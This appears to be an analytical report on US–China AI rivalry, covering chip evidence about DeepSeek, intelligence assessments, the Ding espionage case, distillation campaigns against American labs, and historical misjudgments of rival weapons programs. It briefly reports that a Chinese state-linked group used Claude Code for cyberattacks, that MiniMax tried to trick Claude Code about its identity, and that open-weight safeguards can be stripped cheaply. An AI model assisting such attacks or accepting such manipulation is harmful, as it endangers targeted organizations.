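This is strong evidence that someone created DeepSeek's starting weights on Blackwell chips. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek trained the model on them, because a lab could create the starting weights on one machine and train the model on another. DePue acknowledges this, though using the same cluster for both would be more natural. His study also needs more checking. He says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the results, but he does not name them, and both companies compete with DeepSeek. According to Soha, in mid-November the public code covered only five sets of weights, which did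 not include V4 Pro, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

The weights cannot show where the chips were or who owned them. That matters because Chinese companies could apparently rent Blackwells abroad legally, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, which cites Tom's Hardware. The Commerce Department seems to have taken that possibility seriously, since it announced a rule in November designed to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

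The official's statement contained several separate claims, and they have fared differently.

| Claim in February 2026 | What has emerged since | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained its next model on Blackwells | The weights of both V4 models match Blackwell chips | Published evidence for the starting weights, inference for the training |
| The chips were probably in Inner Mongolia | Nothing public | Official assertion |
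| DeepSeek would remove signs of American chips | DePue found such signs in the published weights | Evidence against complete removal |
| DeepSeek may have violated export controls | DePue's method cannot show how it got access, and renting abroad was apparently legal | Inference |
| The model probably relied on distillation from American models | DePue's method does not address this | Inference |

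Even if the official was entirely right, the claim does not extend to all of China's labs. DePue found that the newest models he could read from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun matched Hopper chips. He estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, with a range of 750 to 6,000, assuming it used the hardware that created the model's initial weights.

### What officials and lawmakers have put in writing

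The intelligence agencies' main public judgment is in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), published in March. About one of its more than 30 pages covers AI, which has a much larger place in the document than it had in 2024 or 2025. The assessment, as quoted in Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), calls China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI. It says China is spreading the technology at home and abroad with the help of its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships.

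Gabbard (2026), then the director of national intelligence, added in her testimony on the assessment that China aims to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030. China's State Council, its cabinet, had already set out that goal in a public plan in 2017, as *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) explains. The assessment's claim that China is the strongest competitor could also have been drawn from public rankings. Both statements are probably right, but they don't show what the agencies know beyond the public record.

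Gabbard was far more specific about other threats. She put al-Qaeda's membership at 15,000 to 28,000 and said the number of missiles able to threaten the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. On Chinese AI, she named no company, did not estimate the gap or the number of chips, and predicted no dates. The agencies may have secret estimates, since the assessment offers policymakers more information "in a classified setting". They may also disagree among themselves or have no estimates.

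Claims about China can become firmer as people repeat them. In her written statement, Gabbard said that in August 2025 "cyber actors" used an AI tool to extort money from hospitals, governments and religious institutions, but she did not say where they came from. Defense One, reporting on the same hearing, described the operation as run from China. Gabbard may have said so aloud, but someone who read only the article would not know that her written statement contains no such claim.

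The longest recent public document is a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models, which the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China published on November 20, 2026. Over seven months the committees requested documents from three American companies, held closed meetings with agencies, businesses and academics, consulted frontier labs and received classified briefings.

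The committees' best evidence is about American customers. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, explained why they use Chinese models and how they choose them. According to OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, 60% of the American traffic it handled in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). The committees could ask Airbnb for its records but had no such power over Moonshot, a Chinese developer.

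The two committees make bolder claims about the Chinese labs, with less support. One finding is that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Account records can show that a Chinese developer collected answers from Claude or ChatGPT, but not how much the answers improved its model. Measuring that would require training the same model again without those answers, which only the developer is in a position to do.

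The committees' chairmen also write that the assumption of a six-month American lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. They rely on an American developer's report in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete software attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. By the chairmen's own account, Mythos Preview had then been a concern for five months, so their example shortens the lag from six months to five. Epoch AI's October estimate for GLM-5.3 would not shorten it at all. The chairmen's stronger argument is that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model for a few thousand dollars, which would be worrying whatever the lag.

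Uren finds the committees "a bit handwavy" about specific security risks. They warn that ordinary tests might not detect problems in Chinese models, but he notes that this is presumably true of any AI system. Tests also can't refute a claim that a model has a flaw they can't detect, so the claim needs other evidence. Some of that evidence may be in the classified annex listed at the end of the table of contents. The annex may contain intercepted plans from a Chinese lab or little more than the names of sources, and readers can't use it to judge the public text until someone declassifies it.

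### Who is supposed to be watching

Several US agencies study Chinese AI projects. The CIA recruits human sources, the NSA intercepts communications, and CAISI tests publicly available models. The Department of Energy, which builds America's nuclear weapons, contributes scientists and computers. The National Intelligence Council, under the director of national intelligence, combines the agencies' views in reports such as the annual threat assessment.

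In October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum that told US military and intelligence agencies to experiment more with the newest AI models and work more closely with American labs. Officials feared that their Chinese counterparts would adopt AI faster. The memorandum also made foreign operations against the American AI industry a top priority for intelligence collection. That task is defensive, and an agency can become very good at catching people who steal from OpenAI and still learn little about what DeepSeek is building. DeepSeek released its R1 model three months after Biden signed the memorandum.

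The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, CAISI and two White House offices to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security. It also ordered regular comparisons of how quickly American and foreign security services were adopting AI.

Warner said at about the time of the plan that American spies had been doing a "crappy job" of tracking China's progress, and that their penetration of Chinese technology companies was "still quite low". He is the best public source on this subject because his committee sees classified material and he has no obvious reason to understate what the agencies can do. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, saw "a huge gap" in understanding of how far China had used DeepSeek for military and intelligence purposes.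 In August, six months after the DeepSeek shock, seven Republican senators were still asking the Commerce Department to investigate DeepSeek and brief Congress on its findings, according to Sen. Budd's office (2025).

CAISI's work is the easiest to verify because it has published detailed tests of Chinese models. The NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency also issued a joint advisory in September 2026, which the House committees used. There is no public information on whether the CIA or the NSA has got any further inside Chinese labs since Warner's complaint. The official's claim about Inner Mongolia might suggest that one of them has, if it came from a source there and not from the newspapers.

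Some of the most useful information was never secret. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the DeepSeek Surprise* argued that intelligence agencies should pay much more attention to technology and economics. In July 2022, Hannas and his colleagues at CSET had already proposed a "watchboard", a system that would follow Chinese papers, institutions and researchers and alert analysts to important changes. They wrote that the United States "currently lacks" one. They built a prototype with initial data on about 30 organizations working on machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces.

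Hannas and colleagues also conceded that they might have overlooked a breakthrough "happening in a provincial lab or hiding in plain sight". DeepSeek, founded the following year in the provincial capital of Hangzhou, fits both descriptions. A watchboard limited to the organizations on the original list would have missed it, but if someone had been reading alerts on new papers and model releases, they could have spotted its reasoning work two months before R1.

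The agencies do not seem to have had a system this effective in early 2025, or DeepSeek would have surprised them less. Private firms have taken on some of the work. In June 2025 Strider, a commercial intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington organization, published the addresses, status and computing capacity of 207 Chinese AI data centers, according to The Washington Times. Such a list helps analysts estimate China's resources but does not show which lab is training what.

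Faster testing would help too. In June 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS urged the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, and wanted the Energy Department to test such systems in secret (CNAS 2026). CAISI and UK AISI came fairly close to that deadline with Kimi K3, reporting on it a week after its release. But even a same-day assessment would give no warning of a model before its release.

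### Why the public record misleads

Intelligence failures become public more easily than successes. DeepSeek publicly embarrassed the agencies, and senators then complained to journalists. If an analyst had correctly predicted the next Chinese release, the prediction would probably have stayed in a classified file to protect its source.

Suppose, for example, that the agencies make 100 judgments about Chinese labs and get 80 right. If half the failures become public but only 5% of the successes do, outsiders will hear of ten failures and four successes and conclude that the agencies are usually wrong.

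Officials can skew the record in the other direction by releasing the successes that suit them. An unnamed official gave Reuters the Blackwell claim while Washington was debating whether Nvidia should sell China its H200, a less advanced chip. Two former officials from Biden's National Security Council promptly used the claim to argue against such sales. Chris McGuire said it showed why exporting any AI chips to China was dangerous, and Saif Khan said H200s would be a lifeline for Chinese companies. The unnamed official's motive is unknown, and the claim could still be true. But an official who had learned that a Chinese lab was doing well without banned chips would have had less reason to tell a reporter.

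DePue's study identified two other companies, MiniMax and Ant Group, as likely users of Blackwell chips. He mentions earlier public allegations only against DeepSeek and Moonshot. American intelligence may have known about MiniMax and Ant for months without saying so publicly, or it may have first learned about them from his website.

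## What does Beijing know about American labs, and what is it trying to build?

Beijing can learn a good deal about American labs without stealing anything, and the public record proves much less theft than officials in Washington allege. In the best-proven case, a Google engineer copied AI secrets for his Chinese ventures, but a judge found too little evidence that he meant to help the Chinese government. There is substantial evidence that Chinese labs train on American models' answers, but most of it comes from the companies that sell access to those models. Nobody appears to have published proof that Chinese hackers have stolen a frontier model.

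### What Beijing can learn openly

American labs publish a great deal apart from their models' weights. They issue long safety reports with new models, and Google's parent company and Meta tell investors what they spend on data centers. Congressional witnesses add details. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the House Intelligence Committee that a grid fault in Northern Virginia on July 22 moved roughly 3,800 megawatts of data-center load onto backup power. His written testimony, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, is free online. An analyst in Beijing could use the figure to estimate the size of the region's data-center cluster, though not how much of it trains AI.

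Chinese intelligence evidently follows American AI models. The Korea Times reported that in September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude and GPT as examples of how AI could help attackers find and exploit software flaws. He could have learned this from the companies' announcements, so his mention of them is poor evidence of what his spies know. Some Chinese hackers have probably used the models themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations.

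Hiring researchers from a rival can bring in knowledge the rival has not published, such as which experiments failed, and this can save a lab months of trying the same ideas. In 2025 ByteDance recruited Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, to lead work on its AI models, and Tencent made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. Companies everywhere recruit from their rivals, and neither hire is evidence of theft. The knowledge researchers bring goes out of date as their old employer keeps working.

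### What Linwei Ding took

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's own AI chips, its network cards and the software that lets thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. The next year he founded another, Zhisuan, and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. While he was in China promoting it, an intern used his Google identification card several times. Prosecutors said this was to make him appear to be at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files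 and a China startup*.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence but left the theft counts in place, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

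The prosecution's evidence included Ding's application to a government talent program in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. The timing probably hurt the prosecution, because he applied in late 2023 and the judge had to decide what he knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026).

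There is proof that Ding stole the files, but no proof of a link to the Chinese state. The files could have helped a Chinese company build a training cluster. They concerned hardware and the software that runs it, so they would not have let anyone run one of Google's models. Published accounts of the trial do not show that a Chinese lab built anything from them.

### What distillation reveals

In distillation as Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described it in 2015, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each possible answer. Paying customers of an American lab usually see only the finished text, so a Chinese lab has to use a simpler version. It sends the teacher a prompt x, receives an answer made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, and adjusts the student to reduce

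L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, and the sum runs over the whole answer. A lower L means the student is more likely to write what the teacher wrote. With enough well-chosen prompts, the student can also learn more general skills, such as checking a calculation or finding a bug.

Distillation does not give the Chinese lab the teacher's weights, training data or plans, and the lab cannot query a model that the American lab has not released. It may be able to estimate the teacher's size roughly from its speed and price. The most valuable outputs are probably chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer, because they show the student how to reach the answer. Distillation therefore helps a Chinese lab improve its own model much more than it helps Beijing predict what an American lab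 will do next.

Distillation can also inform the Americans. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release, so Anthropic learned something about how fast MiniMax works and which skills it wanted.

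*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), collects Anthropic's figures. MiniMax made over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the company American politicians complain about most, only about 150,000. Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million to operators linked to Alibaba, who used almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account, which would be unremarkable for a busy programmer. This low rate per account helps explain why American labs have had what Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate, called "mixed success" in catching misuse. SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's counts.

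### The government's accusation

The White House made a similar accusation in an April 23 memo from its science adviser, Michael Kratsios. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios told federal agencies that actors based mostly in China were using proxy accounts to extract abilities from American models.

The fullest official account followed on September 8, when the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They wrote that the companies hide their location behind gray-market resellers called "transfer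 stations", share pools of premium accounts, and switch automatically to another route when a lab blocks one. MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product.

The methods are plausible and agree with what Anthropic had reported. The company-by-company claims are harder to assess, because the agencies list models and skills without the supporting logs or payment records. Some of the dates also look wrong. The agencies name 12 American models that they say DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight of the 12 came out after R1's release on January 20, 2025, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out only in August or September. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions. If so, the list is weak evidence about how DeepSeek trained the original R1, whose release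 startled Washington.

The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a permissive license, so Moonshot didn't need a false account to use it. The list also includes Claude Fable 5, and the agencies say Moonshot took significant data from it to train Kimi K3. But Anthropic released Fable 5 only about five weeks before K3 came out, and switched it off for part of that time. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in post-training, but hardly in pretraining.

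The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "core" of these companies' development strategy. Five billion tokens would be only about 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3, but a few billion tokens of expert reasoning could be far more useful in post-training than the same amount of ordinary web text.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for its final training run misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. The large cost was what American labs had already spent developing models that could produce such data. The purchase price can hardly be what the agencies mean, since five billion tokens would cost $75,000 at the $15 per million that Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4's output.

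The timing of China's progress doesn't fit the claim very well either. In a chart that SCSP reproduces from Epoch AI, the US–China gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then grew to about nine by November. China therefore did most of its catching up before the campaigns that the agencies describe, and the gap widened during them. But earlier distillation may have gone undetected, and American labs may have sped up in 2025.

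A lab that starts from Claude's answers and then improves its model by its own methods could overtake Claude, at least on some tasks. On the day of the accusation, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). That would be true of a lab that did nothing but copy.

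In September, Anthropic separately alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent some of their own users' requests to Claude. If that is right, anyone who tested those companies' online services might have been partly testing Claude. It would not affect CAISI's tests of downloaded weights.

China's Commerce Ministry answered the three agencies the next day. In the English text in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, a spokesperson called the accusation groundless, described distillation as common practice, and said that American companies' own research reports show they have extensively distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson did not name the companies. When a Chinese lab publishes a model's weights, American developers can distill it without false accounts, so the two cases differ in whether the developer had permission. The spokesperson also objected to the permission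 rules, accusing some American companies of abusing their market power through overly broad geographic restrictions.

The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, and Moonshot declined to comment to AFP, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Moonshot's earlier denial was specifically about K3. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government "likely" knew of the campaigns. Even if they are right, Beijing may not have ordered them.

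### Has China broken into the labs?

Beijing could learn far more from a break-in than from distillation. With stolen weights and enough chips, Chinese engineers could run an unreleased model, and stolen messages could reveal the lab's plans.

The best-documented intrusion at a frontier lab has no known connection to China. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

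Former officials think worse has happened or soon will. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026, Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said American counterintelligence had fallen far behind. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) describes these warnings but no confirmed break-in at a lab. Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, claims that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab. It bases this claim on interviews, which are good evidence that well-placed people are worried but much weaker evidence of what Chinese spies have obtained.

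The suspicion is still reasonable. US officials have concluded several times that China stole secret military data, notably on aircraft, and frontier labs are now an obvious target. A lab that discovered a theft might also keep quiet to avoid losing its customers' confidence.

### Is China trying to build superintelligence?

China's central government has committed itself most clearly to spreading AI through the economy. The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 calls for AI in science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. Its targets are more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The council's 2017 national AI plan also set economic targets, including a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030.

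These documents are the best evidence for Kyle Chan's view that China is mainly pursuing useful AI rather than a single breakthrough. *Full Stack*, a 2025 RAND report that Chan co-wrote, describes state support at every level of the industry, from chips and energy to applications. A focus on adoption also suits the way Beijing manages its officials, because a provincial governor can report how many factories use AI but would struggle to report progress toward superintelligence.

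The leaders of several Chinese labs want more than that. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was superintelligence. Such statements help executives attract researchers and investors, but American executives have the same incentive to make them, and Washington tends to believe the Americans.

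It is less clear whether the Chinese state shares these aims, partly because a key term is hard to translate. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, which would include an ordinary chatbot. English readers who see it translated only as "AGI" may mistake a policy on chatbots for a plan to match the human mind.

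Hannas and his colleagues at CSET think the diffusion account understates the state's ambitions. In a 2025 study of Wuhan, they described a plan to use AI throughout the city, in industry, commerce and state supervision, and argued that the resulting real-world data could provide a path to AGI. If they are right, the AI Plus plan is evidence for both views, because a government could spread AI through its factories partly to make it more general.

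Better evidence would come from choices that cost Beijing something.

| What to watch | If Beijing mainly wants diffusion | If it also wants general or superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips | Officials spread them among many companies, largely to run models for customers | Officials concentrate them in one or two labs for very large training runs |
| The best models | Labs publish them or sell access | Labs keep them for their own research |
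| Research money | It goes to lower costs, reliability and robots | Much of it goes to AI that can do AI research |
| Official targets | Ministries count users and factories | Ministries set secret or public milestones for capability |

The signs from 2026 are mixed. Chinese officials discussed limits on foreign access to unreleased models in July, yet DeepSeek and MiniMax registered in October to release models openly. Commercial or security motives unrelated to superintelligence could explain either one.

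How China allocates its chips would be the best sign of what Beijing is trying to build, but the chip shortage obscures it. Liang said in the same 2024 interview that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A lab that wants superintelligence but can't get enough chips may look much like one that only wants to sell cheap software. The difference should become easier to see if China's own chip production grows, because a government interested only in diffusion would have little reason to give most of the new supply to one lab for a single enormous training run.

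### How Beijing reads American intentions

Chinese officials say that Washington wants to keep AI for itself. In its September statement, the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly over computing power and data, and of using its security agencies to serve private companies. It also called the U.S. distillation accusations evidence of a "pursuit of technological hegemony", according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The same day, Chen and Li (2026) reported in the state-owned Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that experts had warned politicized restrictions would fracture global innovation.

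These statements are public rebuttals written shortly before Xi Jinping was due in Washington, and Chinese leaders may think differently in private. But China was already making this argument in October 2023, when its Global AI Governance Initiative opposed technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI.

Each government thinks the other is involved in what its private companies do. American agencies think Beijing probably knew what the Chinese labs were doing with Claude. China's Commerce Ministry thinks Washington has tied the interests of individual companies to national security. Both may overestimate how well the other side coordinates. Washington was fighting Anthropic in court the same year Beijing accused it of serving American AI companies.

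Beijing also fears AI's political effects, which Americans may overlook. Chen Yixin warned in his article that hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's political and ideological security, for instance by producing fake audio and video to spread rumors on a massive scale. In his view, American AI could endanger the Party's rule as well as the country's computer networks. Washington has a similar worry about models distilled from American ones. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes Kratsios's warning that distillers can remove the mechanisms that keep American models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

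Chinese officials may also suspect that American safety proposals are a way to find out how strong Chinese AI is, though this is harder to document. In its statement, the Commerce Ministry accuses Washington of using distillation as a pretext for suppression and offers professional discussions on the basis of equality, but it does not say that safety proposals are a way to gather information. At the first US–China government talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, the Chinese side protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry.

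Beijing could understandably be suspicious of American safety checks on Chinese models. American experts might ask for early access to a model, the results of dangerous-capability tests, or details of the chips used in training. Officials in Washington could use the same information to estimate how far behind China was and to decide which exports to restrict next. American labs might well hesitate if Beijing asked them for the same things.

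## What happened when earlier governments misjudged a rival's secret program?

Governments have sometimes badly misjudged a rival's secret weapons program, and discovering the mistake seldom led them to build less. In the 1940s the United States overestimated Germany's atomic project and then underestimated the Soviet one. Later it feared hundreds of Soviet missiles that did not exist. The Soviet Union kept up a vast biological weapons program partly because it believed the Americans had one too.

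### The German atomic project

American and British scientists believed, with reason, that Germany might build an atomic bomb first. Two chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Germany later took over a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material useful in nuclear reactors. None of this showed how much progress the Germans had made. According to Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, two physicists on the American project, warned in August 1943 that Germany might have enough material for several bombs by the end of the year.

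The German army decided in early 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war. Heisenberg and his colleagues continued small reactor experiments but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had achieved one in December 1942.

British intelligence had concluded by early 1944 that Germany was doing no large-scale work on an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted proof and sent a mission of soldiers and scientists, code-named Alsos, to follow the Allied armies through Europe. In November 1944, the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read a leading German physicist's papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near building one.

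The Manhattan Project continued anyway. In his memoir *Alsos* (1947), Goudsmit recalls telling an American officer that the United States would no longer have to use its own bomb. The officer replied that if the country had the bomb, it would use it. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos after learning that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, later testified that his staff never worked harder than they did after Germany surrendered. By then they had another target, since Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Einstein as saying in 1947 that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb".

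### The Soviet bomb of 1949

In July 1949, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and would most probably have one by mid-1953. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, had told Congress after the war that it might take 15 to 20 years. He based this partly on uranium supply, because the United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's best ore and he thought the Soviet Union had little of its own. Analysts knew about Soviet mining in East Germany but very little about the reactors and laboratories the ore was for.

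The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), describes a project that had first claim on the country's resources and used uranium captured in Germany. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Holloway thinks spying saved the Soviet scientists a year or two, so without it the estimate of 1950 to 1953 might have been about right.

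The Americans discovered their mistake within days, because an Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska on September 3 collected radioactive dust. But the news spread slowly inside the government. Donald Steury, a CIA historian, writes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) that a CIA memorandum dated September 20, three weeks after the explosion, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

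Policy changed quickly this time. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, although a panel of scientists advising the Atomic Energy Commission had opposed a crash program.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a similar rocket in October. The US Air Force then forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 ICBMs by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. It based the forecast on what Soviet factories could produce, according to Minval, an Azerbaijani news site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged fears of a Soviet lead by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made this feared lead, known as the "missile gap", an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

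American spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union without finding missile bases, but they had covered too little of the country to settle the argument. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all the earlier spy flights combined. But in June 1961 the intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers. After more satellite photographs, a now-declassified national intelligence estimate in September put the number at 10 to 25. Historians now think about four were ready for combat. The early Soviet missile was expensive and slow to fuel, so the Soviet government had chosen to wait for a better one.

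In March 1961, before the September estimate, Kennedy sped up the Polaris missile submarine program and doubled the planned capacity for producing Minuteman, a new land-based missile, even though his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February that there was no missile gap. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris missiles. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) attributes the size of this force largely to bargaining between the White House, the Air Force and Congress. President Johnson later said of the years before satellites, "We were building things we didn't need to build."

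American analysts misjudged the Soviet missile program again after getting one estimate right. Having learned to distrust alarming forecasts, they underestimated the Soviet buildup through much of the 1960s. By about 1970, the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States then destroyed its stockpile. Many Soviet officials thought he was lying. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet program who defected in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had hidden their work better.

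The Soviets had some evidence for suspecting a secret American biological weapons program. The US Army kept studying dangerous germs for defensive purposes, and a defensive laboratory can look much like an offensive one from outside. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small supply of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, has reported that US counterintelligence used double agents to feed Moscow false hints of a secret program. If he is right, Washington helped create a fear that harmed its own interests.

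The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then greatly expanded its own weapons program, although the United States had no offensive program. The Soviet program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Soviet biologists who said that fear of an American program led them to favor progress over safety.

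That testimony may be somewhat self-serving, since a weapons scientist would prefer to remember himself as defending his country. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes other motives. For example, leading Soviet biologists wanted money and prestige for their neglected field and persuaded the leadership that the new genetics had military uses. Belief in an American program probably made the spending easier to defend without being its main cause.

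Alibek says he stopped believing in a secret American program in December 1991, when he joined a Soviet delegation that visited American sites and found old weapons buildings abandoned or converted to other uses. He says his superiors still wanted a report that accused the Americans. President Yeltsin ordered an end to Russia's offensive program in April 1992, and many civilian institutes complied. But Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors, and the US State Department maintains that an offensive program continues, which Russia denies.

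### Three patterns

The four cases support, to different degrees, three possible lessons: secrecy leads governments to overestimate a rival, governments underestimate a determined latecomer, and weapons programs continue after the threats that justified them have gone.

| Case | A government overestimated a secret program | A government underestimated a latecomer | A program outlived its original reason |
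|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | Yes, the United States | Germany underestimated the Americans | Yes, though Japan had become a new reason |
| Soviet bomb | No | Yes, the United States | No, the threat was real |
| Missile gap | Yes, the United States | Not in 1957–61, but later in the 1960s | Yes |
| Soviet biological weapons | Yes, the Soviet Union | No, though the West underestimated an established program | Yes |

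Secrecy led governments to overestimate some rival programs and underestimate others. The direction of the error seems to have depended on what analysts used in place of direct evidence. The Air Force assumed that the Soviet Union would build as many missiles as its factories allowed. Groves assumed that a shortage of uranium ore would delay the Soviet bomb. Soviet officials, who were breaking the biological weapons treaty themselves, readily believed that the Americans were too.

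Of the four cases, only the 1949 Soviet test is a clear example of a government underestimating a latecomer. The Germans made a similar mistake about the Americans, though Germany had started first. In August 1945, British officers secretly recorded captured German physicists, and Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The four cases can't show how often latecomers catch up, because people forget the ones that gave up.

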